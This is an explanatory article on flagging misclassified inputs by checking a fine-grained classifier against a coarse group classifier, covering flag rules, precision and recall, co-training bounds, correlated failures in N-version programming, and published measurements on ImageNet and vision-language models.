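# Detecting misclassified inputs by consistency checks between fine and coarse classifiers

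## How the check works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Given a photograph, it computes a number between 0 and 1 for each category. The numbers add up to 1, and the category with the highest number becomes the label. Practitioners call these numbers class probabilities, but labels with probability 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times out of ten.

The check relies on a label hierarchy, a table or tree that records which broad group each specific label belongs to. For example, a beagle is a dog, and a pickup is a truck. Suppose a photo library runs two classifiers on every picture. The fine classifier chooses from specific labels such as beagle, pug, pickup and fire engine, while the coarse classifier, or group classifier, chooses only between dog and truck. If one labels a picture "beagle" and the other labels it "truck", at least one classifier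 is wrong, and the library's owner can tell without looking at the picture. This is useful because counting a classifier's mistakes normally requires true labels, and labeling bird species or aircraft variants takes an expert.

### The rule

Write f(x) for the label that the fine classifier gives to an input x, g(x) for the group that the group classifier gives, and π for the table that maps each specific label to its group. The system puts a flag on x when

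π(f(x)) ≠ g(x).

Let y be the true specific label of an input x, so that π(y) is its true group. If both classifiers are right, then f(x) = y and g(x) = π(y), so π(f(x)) = g(x) and there is no flag. A flag therefore means that at least one of the two labels is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Labels can also be wrong without a flag, because the fine classifier may confuse two labels in the same group, such as pug and beagle, or both classifiers may agree on the wrong group.

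The argument assumes that x has exactly one true label, that this label is on the list, and that the table is correct. It also assumes that each label belongs to only one group, which is not true of some hierarchies. *BMFM-RNA* (2025), a paper on models of gene activity in cells, uses a hierarchy where a label may have several parent groups, so the rule must be "flag x when g(x) is not among the parent groups of f(x)".

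Contradictions of this kind are common in current systems. In *Beyond Flat Labels*, Tao, Sastry and colleagues (2026) describe them in models that match images to text, and trace them to training. Training usually moves an image's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of all other captions in the batch. When a batch includes captions from several levels of the taxonomy, a caption that correctly names an animal's order can be treated as wrong for a picture captioned with its species.

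### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

The rule above uses only the top label from each classifier and throws the rest away. A graded version keeps all the probabilities. Add up the fine classifier's probabilities p(c) within each group k to get a total a(k), and compare it with the probability u(k) that the group classifier gives to the same group. One common measure of the gap is total variation:

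TV = ½ Σₖ |u(k) − a(k)|.

The total variation between the two sets of group probabilities is 0 when they match exactly and 1 when they give no probability to the same group. Suppose the fine classifier gives beagle 0.90, pug 0.08 and pickup 0.02, for group totals of 0.98 for dog and 0.02 for truck, while the group classifier gives dog 0.55 and truck 0.45. The simple rule doesn't flag the input, because both top labels fall in the dog group. But the total variation is 0.43, and a cautious operator might want to check the input.

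The threshold for the graded check has to be set on data from the system being checked, because the size of gap that deserves a look depends on the system. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, gave 2,500 short texts to each of two text classifiers, asking once for the broad category and once for the specific label. Across three datasets, the mean gap, measured as total variation, ranged from 0.219 to 0.349 for Jev, a commercial service, and from 0.424 to 0.689 for Laya, a model of about 421 million parameters that Joy ran locally. The gap can be large even when the fine classifier is very good: Jev's largest mean gap was on CLINC150, a collection of user requests, where its specific labels were right 91.0% of the time.

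Another way to measure the disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Gao, Liang and colleagues (2025) use in *Cross-Hierarchical Bidirectional Consistency Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Classification*. They store the hierarchy as a grid of zeros and ones and multiply the fine probabilities by it to get group totals, then measure the distance between the two levels. They prefer this measure to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which requires treating one distribution as the reference, because neither level is an obvious choice. They use the distance to train a network, but it could also be used to rank inputs for review. A cruder option is a pair of thresholds. In *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026), the rule applies only when the fine classifier is confident and the group classifier gives the matching group too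 little probability, with both thresholds set at 0.5 after a small search. The system then overwrites the group label without alerting anyone, which assumes that the confident fine label is correct.

### Where the group label comes from

The coarse label is useful for this check only if it can be right when the fine label is wrong. Systems get the coarse label in three main ways, which differ considerably in how well they meet this condition.

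The most independent coarse classifier is a separately trained model. In *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023) trained one network on 1,010 species and another on the 72 genera that contain them. They multiplied each species probability by the probability of its genus and took the highest product as the new label, which lowered the error rate from 36.44% to 35.33%. When they instead computed the genus probabilities by summing the species network's own outputs, the error rate was almost unchanged at 36.36%. The experiment corrected labels rather than flagging inputs, but it suggests that the second network carried information the first lacked. The networks were still only partly independent. They had the same design and learned from the same photographs, so a misleading image can cause errors in both.

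An arrangement that needs less computation puts two output layers on one shared network. The network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, which one layer uses to predict a specific label and the other uses to predict a group. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Your “Flamingo” is My “Bird”*, also fed the features reserved for the fine label into the group layer, because they had found that fine features help the group classifier while training on groups harms the fine one. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it has a drawback for error detection because a fault in the shared features affects both labels.

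Flag rates fit that account. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of test images on which the levels contradict each other, which is the share the rule would flag. On Living-17, an image set with 17 groups and 34 specific labels, the levels contradicted each other on 17.11% of images with separate networks and 10.50% with a shared network of the same general type. Some of that difference comes from better classification, since the shared network was also more accurate at both levels. The figures don't show how many contradictions disappeared because the shared network made fewer mistakes and how many because its two layers made matching ones. Asking one language-based model two questions, as Joy did, also belongs near the shared end of the scale, because the same weights produce both answers.

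The last source needs no second model at all. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) defines the probability of a group as the sum of the probabilities of the specific labels under it, and the group with the largest sum can serve as g(x). It may seem that such a group could never contradict the top label, but it can. Take an image with these fine probabilities:

| Specific label | Probability | Group | Group total |
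|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 0.35 | Truck | 0.35 |
| Beagle | 0.25 | Dog | 0.65 |
| Pug | 0.22 | Dog | 0.65 |
| Terrier | 0.18 | Dog | 0.65 |

The top label is "pickup", but the top group is dog. The classifier splits the probability for dog among three breeds, so "pickup" has the highest probability of any single label. The rule correctly flags the image, because "pickup" is more likely wrong than right if the probabilities are even roughly correct. The graded check would find no discrepancy here, because u and a are equal by construction.

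Summed probabilities can flag an input only when the fine classifier's top label has a probability of 0.5 or less. If that probability is above 0.5, the label's group total is too, so no other group can have a higher total. Anyone looking at the probabilities would already distrust the inputs this check can flag. The sums come from the fine classifier's own output, so they add no new evidence about the image.

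### What a flag can mean

Ideally, a flag means that the fine label is wrong. Park and colleagues show a picture of a monitor that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, placed in the correct group, "Equipment", but gave the specific label "Miniskirt". A reviewer who sees this flag only has to correct the label.

But the group label may be the one that is wrong. For models that answer questions put in words, broad categories are often not easier than specific ones, though people tend to assume they are. Joy found that Jev chose the right broad domain for only 68.3% of the 1,000 CLINC150 requests, but the right specific intent for 91.0%. In tests by Tao and colleagues, BioCLIP, a model for identifying organisms, named the species correctly for 50.79% of images but the order, a much broader group, for only 26.95%. Laya did better on broad categories in the TREC question set, getting 89.2%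 of them right compared with 28.8% of specific labels. Interpreting a flag therefore requires knowing which of the two classifiers is weaker.

Sometimes both labels describe something that is in the input. One of Park and colleagues' examples contains a bicycle and a feather boa. The fine classifier gave the correct label, "Feather Boa", and the group classifier gave "Motor Vehicle". Heat maps showed that the two classifiers had used different parts of the image. The input may also be of a kind that is missing from the label set. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) includes a photograph with the official label "suit" that also contains an ordinary bicycle. The label set has no entry for ordinary bicycles, and the model labelled this one as a tandem.

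A flag can also result from how the table assigns intents to domains. For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev assigned the correct intent, pay_bill, a probability of 1.000. When asked for the domain, it favoured "utility" and gave no probability to banking, where the dataset puts bill payment. Joy interprets this as a clash between the everyday sense of "utility" and the dataset's own category, and both answers are defensible. Such flags tend to occur in large numbers. Changing one row of the table or rewording one category could clear them all, so relabelling the inputs one at a time is the wrong remedy.

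Models that choose from a written list of options can also change their answer when the options are reordered. Joy reshuffled the options four times for each of 30 texts per dataset and found that the specific label changed in 5.8% of comparisons for Jev on CLINC150 and in 61.7% for Laya. With a model as unstable as Laya, a flag may reflect only the order of the options.

### Precision, recall and the review budget

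Flags have many causes, so their value is measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs whose fine label is wrong. Recall is the share of wrong fine labels that the check flags. If a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 pictures and the check flags 60, of which 45 are mislabelled, the precision is 75% and the recall is 45%.

The check can have low precision in finding wrong intents, as Joy's figures for Jev show. Of the 1,000 requests, 910 had the right intent and 683 had the right domain. At least 227 therefore had the right intent but the wrong domain, and the rule flags all of these. Only 90 requests had the wrong intent, so even if the check had caught all of them, its precision could not have exceeded 90 in 317, or about 28%. At least one of the two labels would still be wrong in every flagged request, but most of the flags would be useless to somebody who wants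 to repair the fine labels.

People then review the flagged inputs, and the number or share of inputs they have time to review is the review budget. A check that flags 17% of all pictures is of limited use to a team with time to review 2%, unless the flagged pictures are ranked, as they are in the graded version of the check.

Any consistency check has to beat a much simpler method, the confidence baseline, which ranks inputs by the fine classifier's highest class probability and sends the lowest to review. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time. The method needs no hierarchy or second model, and it can flag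 exactly as many inputs as reviewers can handle. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it "nontrivial to surpass". In a fair comparison, both methods flag the same number of inputs. If the check flags 171 pictures, they should be compared with the 171 pictures that have the lowest confidence, not with those below an arbitrary cut-off.

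The baseline's main weakness is mistakes made with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong labels had a mean probability of 66% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on handwritten digits. Jev gave its chosen intent a probability of at least 0.8 on 849 of the CLINC150 requests, and 28 of those intents were wrong. A reviewer who starts with the least confident labels reaches these 28 very late, or never if the budget runs out first. Summing Jev's own probabilities within each domain cannot flag any of them, because an intent with a probability above one half always gives its domain the highest total. A separately trained group classifier could flag them if the wrong intent is in a different domain from the right one and the second model does not make the same mistake.

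## When disagreement is evidence of an error: the theory

The precision and recall of the flags can be calculated from five rates, which describe how often each classifier is wrong and how often their mistakes coincide. It is hard to learn anything about these rates without true labels. Theorems from machine learning and the study of redundant software help, but all of them need assumptions about how the two classifiers' mistakes are related.

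### Precision and recall from five rates

As before, f is the fine classifier, g is the group classifier, and π(f(x)) is the group that contains the fine label. The five rates are:

- a, the share of all inputs on which f makes a cross-group error, such as calling a beagle a pickup;
- w, the share of all inputs on which f makes a within-group error, such as calling a beagle a pug;
- s, the chance that g picks the same wrong group when f has crossed groups;
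- c_w, the chance that g is wrong when f has made a within-group error;
- c_0, the chance that g is wrong when f is right.

The rule flags a cross-group error unless g picks the same wrong group, so these errors produce flags on a(1−s) of all inputs. The group classifier doesn't have to be right for the rule to flag an error. If f labels a beagle "pickup" and g labels it "bird", both are wrong, but the rule still flags the picture.

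After a within-group error, π(f(x)) is the true group. A flag then appears only if g is wrong, which adds w·c_w. The same holds when f is right, except that the flag now falls on a correct fine label. In total:

true flags: T = a(1−s) + w·c_w

false flags: F = (1−a−w)·c_0

precision = T / (T+F), recall = T / (a+w)

"False" refers only to the fine label here. Each false flag still marks a mistake by the group classifier.

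If the group classifier is perfect, s, c_w and c_0 are all zero. Then T equals a and F equals zero, so precision is 100% and recall is a/(a+w). This recall is low when the fine classifier mostly confuses one breed of dog with another, because the check can catch a within-group error only when the group classifier is also wrong.

An example shows this without the formula. Suppose we shuffle any fine classifier's labels inside each group, so that it answers "pug" where it used to answer "beagle", "terrier" where it used to answer "pug", and so on. The shuffled classifier may now be wrong about every dog in the collection. But π(f(x)) is unchanged for every picture, so the rule flags the same pictures. No statistic that depends only on π(f(x)) and g(x) can distinguish the two classifiers, however good g is and however many unlabelled pictures there are.

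### A worked example

Suppose a system processes 10,000 inputs with a = 4%, w = 16%, s = 0.25, c_w = 3% and c_0 = 2%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real system. They give:

| Fine label | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group error | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Within-group error | 1,600 | 48 | 1,552 |
| Right | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 |
| Total | 10,000 | 508 | 9,492 |

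Of the 508 flagged inputs, 348 have a wrong fine label, so the precision is 68.5%. The fine classifier made 2,000 errors, so the recall is 17.4%. Of the 9,492 inputs without a flag, 1,652 have a wrong label. Before the check, a randomly chosen label had a 20% chance of being wrong. A flag raises that chance to 68.5%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 17.4%, which matches the recall by coincidence.

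A flag multiplies the odds of an error by recall/c_0. In the example, the rule flags 17.4% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones, so a flag is 8.7 times as likely on a wrong label and raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to about 2.2:1. A flag is evidence of an error whenever recall is larger than c_0, but this is a weak requirement. An operator will usually want flagged labels to be wrong more often than right, which requires T to be larger than F. With the example's 348 true flags, g would have to be wrong on fewer than 4.35% of the 8,000 inputs that f gets right. The limit is this low because f gets so many inputs right that even a small error rate on them produces many false flags.

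The results change considerably when the rates do:

| Group classifier | Flags | Wrong fine labels flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 508 | 348 | 68.5% | 17.4% |
| Shares more mistakes with f (s = 0.75) | 308 | 148 | 48% | 7.4% |
| In a changed environment (c_w = c_0 = 10%) | 1,260 | 460 | 36.5% | 23% |
| Perfect | 400 | 400 | 100% | 20% |

The second row could describe two output layers on one shared network. The check produces 200 fewer true flags but the same number of false ones.

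In the third row, recall rises even though the group classifier g is worse. Suppose a camera is moved to a new site, and g now errs on 10% of the pictures that f puts in the right group. Some of these are pictures that f mislabels within the right group, and the rule now flags 160 of those errors instead of 48. This is not an improvement, because only 112 of the 752 flags added at the new site fall on wrong labels, and 752 inputs picked at random would have included about 150. A new site would probably make f worse too, but the example keeps f fixed to isolate the effect of g.

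Inputs that are hard for both classifiers affect the check in two opposite ways. A blurred photograph may lead both classifiers to the same wrong group, which raises s and hides a cross-group error. It may also lead f to the wrong breed and g to the wrong group, which raises c_w above c_0 and exposes an error the check would otherwise miss. In the example the first effect is much larger, since shared errors remove 100 true flags and the difference between c_w and c_0 adds 16.

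Without true labels, an operator sees only the number of flags, and very different systems can produce the same number. With s = 0.75 and with c_w and c_0 both at 4.25%, the rule would again flag 508 of the 10,000 inputs, but only 168 of the flagged labels would be wrong, a precision of 33%. The number of flags does give a lower bound on error. At least one classifier is wrong about the group of each flagged input, so the cross-group error rate of f and the error rate of g must add up to at least the share of inputs flagged, here 5.08%. It gives no upper bound, because two classifiers that always make the same mistake never disagree. An upper bound requires an assumption about how the classifiers' mistakes are related.

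### A bound from independent views

Co-training learns two classification rules from mostly unlabelled data, with each rule using a different part of the input. For example, to decide whether a phrase names a person, an organisation or a location, one rule may use only the phrase and the other only the words around it. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that if two such rules agree often enough, each must have a low error rate. Their proof assumes that the two parts, or "views", are independent given the true label. This means that once you know the phrase names a person, you can't learn anything more about which name it is from the surrounding words.

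The bound works one label at a time. Among the inputs to which the second rule gives label i, let D be the share on which the first rule gives some other label, and let A = 1−D be the share on which the two agree. Let ε be an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for more complicated rules. Then, with a probability that the user chooses in advance,

error rate of the first rule on label i ≤ (D+ε) / (A−D−2ε),

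provided that the denominator is positive for every label. With a very large sample ε is close to zero, and the bound becomes D/(1−2D). A disagreement of 5% then limits the error rate to 5.6%, and a disagreement of 20% limits it only to 33%. At 50% the bound disappears. Either rule may also decline to answer, in which case the error rate counts only the inputs on which the first rule gives an answer.

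This works because, under the independence assumption, only the true label connects the two views. Two rules that agree closely must therefore both track it, unless they give every input the same label. The condition on the denominator excludes that case, since such rules never use the other labels. The theorem holds only up to a renaming of the labels, because two rules that label every dog a truck and every truck a dog also agree perfectly. Matching the names to the classes takes a small labelled sample.

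The bound applies to the consistency check with π(f(x)) and g(x) as the two rules and the groups as the labels. It then limits how often f predicts a label in the wrong group. It does not limit w, because π removes within-group errors before the comparison.

The bound can fail when the two classifiers share too many mistakes. In the worked example, suppose the two groups are equally common, mistakes are symmetrical between them, sampling error is negligible, and the true cross-group error rate is 4%. Flags on 5.08% of inputs give a bound of 5.7%, which holds even though the classifiers are already far from independent. With s = 0.75, flags fall to 3.08% and the bound to 3.3%, which is below the true rate. An operator who relied on this bound would conclude that the fine classifier had improved, when the two classifiers had only come to share more mistakes.

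Dasgupta and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong" and say it is at best approximately true in practice. They suggest allowing a small amount of dependence between the views, but leave this to future work. Later theory still needs a similar condition. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) finds that when the views are insufficient to determine the label, co-training can improve weak classifiers if the two views carry sufficiently diverse information. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) subtracts a bonus for agreement from its bound on the error rate, and derives the bonus by assuming conditional independence. Two image classifiers that receive the same pixels don't have separate views.

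Sorting by group makes independence still harder to achieve. Even if the two classifiers' mistakes are independent given the breed, some breeds may be hard for both. If g mistakes a dog for something else, the dog is more likely to belong to one of those breeds, so f is more likely to have crossed groups as well. The mistakes are then dependent given the group.

### Why separately built systems fail together

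Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable through redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. If each of two programs fails once in a thousand runs, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same run only once in a million.

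Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. They imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, and draw two programs from the population independently. On any particular input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

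P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. So as long as some inputs are harder than others, programs from teams that never met will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence.

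The difference is tiny for the coins, but it can be large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If two such programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be about 0.00003, but it is actually 0.0037. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

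That conditional probability plays the same role as s in the consistency check, where a classifier fails if it points to the wrong group. If there are only two groups, two classifiers that both fail must choose the same wrong one, so the check does not flag the input. With more groups, they may choose different wrong ones, so s can be lower than the chance that both fail.

A fine classifier and a group classifier don't come from the same population, however, because their developers train them for different tasks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. Write θ_f(x) for the chance that a fine classifier trained in a given way crosses groups on x, and θ_g(x) for the chance that a group classifier is wrong about it. The probability that both fail is then

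E[θ_f]·E[θ_g] + Cov(θ_f, θ_g).

Since E[θ_f] is the cross-group error rate a, dividing by it gives, for two groups,

s = E[θ_g] + Cov(θ_f, θ_g) / a.

The value of 0.25 in the worked example could easily arise if both classifiers have trouble with the same blurred photographs. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 inputs are blurred. The fine classifier, f, puts half of these in the wrong group, and the group classifier, g, misplaces 40% of them. On the other 9,500 photographs, f makes 150 cross-group errors and g makes 95 errors. If the two classifiers' mistakes are independent of each other within the blurred set and within the sharp set, they share about 100 mistakes on blurred photographs and one or two on sharp ones. Since f makes 400 cross-group errors altogether, s is about 0.25. If the mistakes were independent over the whole collection, the classifiers would share only about 12.

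The covariance can in principle be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one classifier are easy for the other. The check would then miss fewer errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and they recommend measuring the dependence. The formula still implies that a group classifier is more useful if it has trouble with different inputs from the fine classifier, for example because it works from sound recordings rather than photographs.

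The second method must be reasonably reliable as well as different. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two individually inferior methods can make a better pair than the two best ones if they differ enough, but that a very different second method can be so unreliable that it makes the pair worse. They are discussing systems such as reactor protection, where either program can order a shutdown and the danger is that both fail. A consistency check has the further problem of false flags. In the worked example, reducing s from 0.25 to 0.05 would add 80 true flags, but if the more independent group classifier were also wrong on 3% of correctly labelled inputs instead of 2%, it would add 80 false ones too.

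### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated tests and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

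Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

Individual pairs could be much worse than this. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 of the million tests, or 0.23%, and one from Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, both programs would have failed the same test about twice. They did so 325 times, which means the Virginia program failed 35% of the tests that the Irvine program failed. A check that compared these two programs' answers would have missed many of their errors, unless their wrong answers differed.

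About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases with the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

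Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report that majority-vote systems of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment covered only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to others. For classifiers, the result is probably best read as a warning that s can be far above the group classifier's ordinary error rate. If anything, classifiers have more ways to fail together than the students' programs did, since two networks trained on the same photographs can also learn the same wrong labels and misleading backgrounds.

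Adding more classifiers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of majority voting for a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. Five programs reduced the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, while independence would have predicted a reduction of more than five orders of magnitude. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs instead of five. On any input that more than half of the population gets wrong, extra voters make a wrong majority more likely. A panel of group classifiers would face the same limits if all its members came from similar training. Language models now make it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with this. Versions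 written by one language model seem to be a clear case of draws from a single population.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Two classifiers can't reveal their own error rates by agreeing or disagreeing, because there is one observed rate and at least two unknowns. Three classifiers can, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a dog, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

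A₁₂ = (1−e₁)(1−e₂) + e₁e₂,

which rearranges to 2A₁₂ − 1 = (1−2e₁)(1−2e₂). Each of the other two pairs gives an equation of the same form, and combining them yields

(1−2e₁)² = (2A₁₂−1)(2A₁₃−1) / (2A₂₃−1).

If the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of pictures, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, one solution is error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Because the left side is a square, error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% fit equally well. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

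The method is also sensitive to shared mistakes. Suppose that the second and third classifiers share training data and are both wrong on 10% of the pictures, rather than the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement rises from 62% to 70%, and nothing else changes. The formula then gives error rates of about 19%, 11% and 24%. The first classifier is still the best of the three, but it appears worse than the second because the second and third agree more often.

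Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, estimated accuracy from how often classifiers agree, relaxing some of the usual independence assumptions. They report estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach*, added the logic that underlies the consistency check. They used NELL, which reads text and sorts noun phrases into categories such as city, animal and bird. Several classifiers vote yes or no on each category, and two kinds of constraint connect the categories. Subsumption means that anything in the narrower category is also in the broader one, so every bird is an animal. Mutual exclusion means that nothing can belong to both categories, so no animal is a city.

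The method treats both the true answers and the classifiers' error rates as unknowns. Under some of its rules, a classifier's answer matches the truth unless the classifier is making an error. The subsumption rule adds that if a phrase truly belongs to the category "cat" and a classifier denies that it belongs to "animal", that classifier is making an error. Because the true category is unknown, the method allows every statement to be partly true, penalizes each rule in proportion to how badly it is broken, and looks for the values with the lowest total penalty. A contradiction between "cat" and "not an animal" can therefore count against either answer, depending on what the other classifiers answered and how reliable they seem elsewhere, whereas the simple check doesn't determine which answer is wrong.

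Without constraints, this method has the same ambiguity as the three-classifier formula. Reversing all the true answers and replacing each error rate e with 1 − e satisfies the rules equally well. The constraints sometimes remove this ambiguity. When they don't, Platanios and colleagues assume that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

On 553,940 noun phrases with a hierarchy of categories, the distance between the method's estimated error rates and the true ones was 0.180, compared with 0.291 for the best earlier method and 0.303 for a plain majority vote. (These distances are not percentage points and are useful only for comparing methods.) With seven categories and mutual exclusion as the only constraint, the distance was 0.152, compared with 0.229 for the best competitor. The constraints probably explain only part of this advantage, since the method also gave the closest error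 estimates on the datasets without constraints. Because its basic rules amount to a weighted majority vote, a mistake that all the classifiers share will go undetected unless it breaks a constraint.

Most of this method does not apply to a single fine classifier paired with a group classifier. The fine classifier gives exactly one label per input, so it cannot violate mutual exclusion by labeling something both a beagle and a pug. Only subsumption remains, and it cannot reveal that a beagle was mislabeled as a pug, because both labels imply "dog". Estimating the within-group error rate from agreement would require more classifiers that choose among the specific labels, and all of them could well confuse two breeds that look alike.

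## Measurements of which errors cross groups and which are shared

The check can work well only if a fair number of the fine classifier's errors cross groups, and in published measurements such errors are often a minority. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, took 253 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorted them into ten groups such as bird, dog, car and truck. They trained one network to choose among the 253 classes and another of the same design to choose among the ten groups. On 12,650 test images, the fine network was right 71.18% of the time, and they report 96.52% accuracy for the group network.

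Wen and colleagues don't report how often the fine network predicted a class in the wrong group, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If this happened as often as the group network erred, it happened on 3.48% of the images. The fine network misclassified 28.82% of the images, so about 12% of its errors crossed groups, and a consistency check against a perfect group classifier would have a recall of about 12%.

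Another of their experiments suggests a similar figure. They trained a separate network for each group and sent each image to the network for its true group, which raised accuracy by 3.89 points to 75.07%. If the gain came only from knowing the group, the fine network must have put at least 3.89% of the images in the wrong group, which is 13.5% of its errors. The specialised networks may also have been better at telling breeds apart, in which case the figure could be lower.

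Knowing the group corrected 31% of the mistakes on cars and trucks but only 8% of those on dogs, where it lowered the 36% error rate by about 3 percentage points. Dogs make up 116 of the 253 classes, which lowers the overall figure. The check would have been able to catch a larger share of the errors in a collection with fewer dog breeds.

### Cars, trucks and the choice of groups

The choice of groups also affects how reliable the group classifier is. Wen and colleagues' group network classified 97.74% of dogs correctly, but only 78.86% of trucks. It labelled 17.71% of trucks as cars and 8.40% of cars as trucks. Given the number of test images in each group, these rates imply that its "dog" labels were correct 98.5% of the time and its "car" labels 84%. If the fine label is "pickup", a group label of "car" is therefore much weaker evidence against it than a group label of "dog".

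Wen and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.52%, but the rows of the confusion table, weighted by the number of test images, give 95.70%. They give 96.52% if confusing cars and trucks doesn't count as an error, which may be how Wen and colleagues calculated it. Using 95.70% raises the estimated share of cross-group errors from 12% to 15%.

Merging cars and trucks into one motor-vehicle group would cut the group network's error rate on trucks from 21% to about 3%, if it otherwise answered as before. But the check could no longer catch a pickup labelled as a sports car.

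*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* applies this kind of merging to all 1,000 classes, manually grouping those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. This produced 161 groups with a median of four classes each, and left 74 classes ungrouped. Across 962 models, confusions within a group explained up to 88% of a model's errors on organisms and up to 50% of its errors on artifacts. For the models with these highest shares, even a perfect group classifier would expose half of the errors on artifacts but only 12% of those on organisms.

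This result is partly because the groups were built around likely confusions. The organism groups were also larger, averaging 9.8 classes against 5.3 for the artifact groups, which leaves more room for errors inside them. In any such check, keeping similar classes in the same group makes the group classifier accurate but hides most of the fine classifier's errors. Separating them exposes more errors but also produces more false flags.

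The check may find fewer errors as models improve. In the same study, the share of errors that none of the paper's explanations covered fell quickly as accuracy rose. These unexplained errors all cross the boundaries of the 161 groups, because the sorting procedure removes within-group confusions first. The procedure also removes predictions that count as wrong only because the label is incomplete, and flagging these would be a false alarm. For example, one photograph labeled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. Missing labels of this kind accounted for up to 60% of apparent errors.

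Some groups are too vague to check against. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) left hierarchies derived from ImageNet out of its tests for this reason. In one question about a picture of a desktop computer, the options included "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", but only "machine" was marked correct. A group classifier that chose "electronic device" would contradict the table even though that label fits the picture.

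### Right species, wrong group

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so one model can serve as both the fine and the group classifier. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested how well this works in *The LLM Bottleneck*, using about a million multiple-choice questions. They asked about each image at every level of the hierarchy, such as order, family, genus and species. Each question offered the correct label and the three wrong labels that a separate model rated most similar to the image.

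They report how often a model named the specific label correctly and how often it got every level right. The difference between the two is the share of images with a correct specific label and at least one wrong group, all of which a check against every level would flag falsely. As in Joy's test of Jev, this limits the precision, here to at most

(1 − accuracy on specific labels) / (1 − accuracy on all levels together).

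The last column below applies this formula to some of their results.

| Model and images | Specific label wrong | Specific label right, some group wrong | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, birds | 12.8% | 5.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, plants | 37.1% | 27.4% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, artifacts | 14.0% | 58.5% | 19% |
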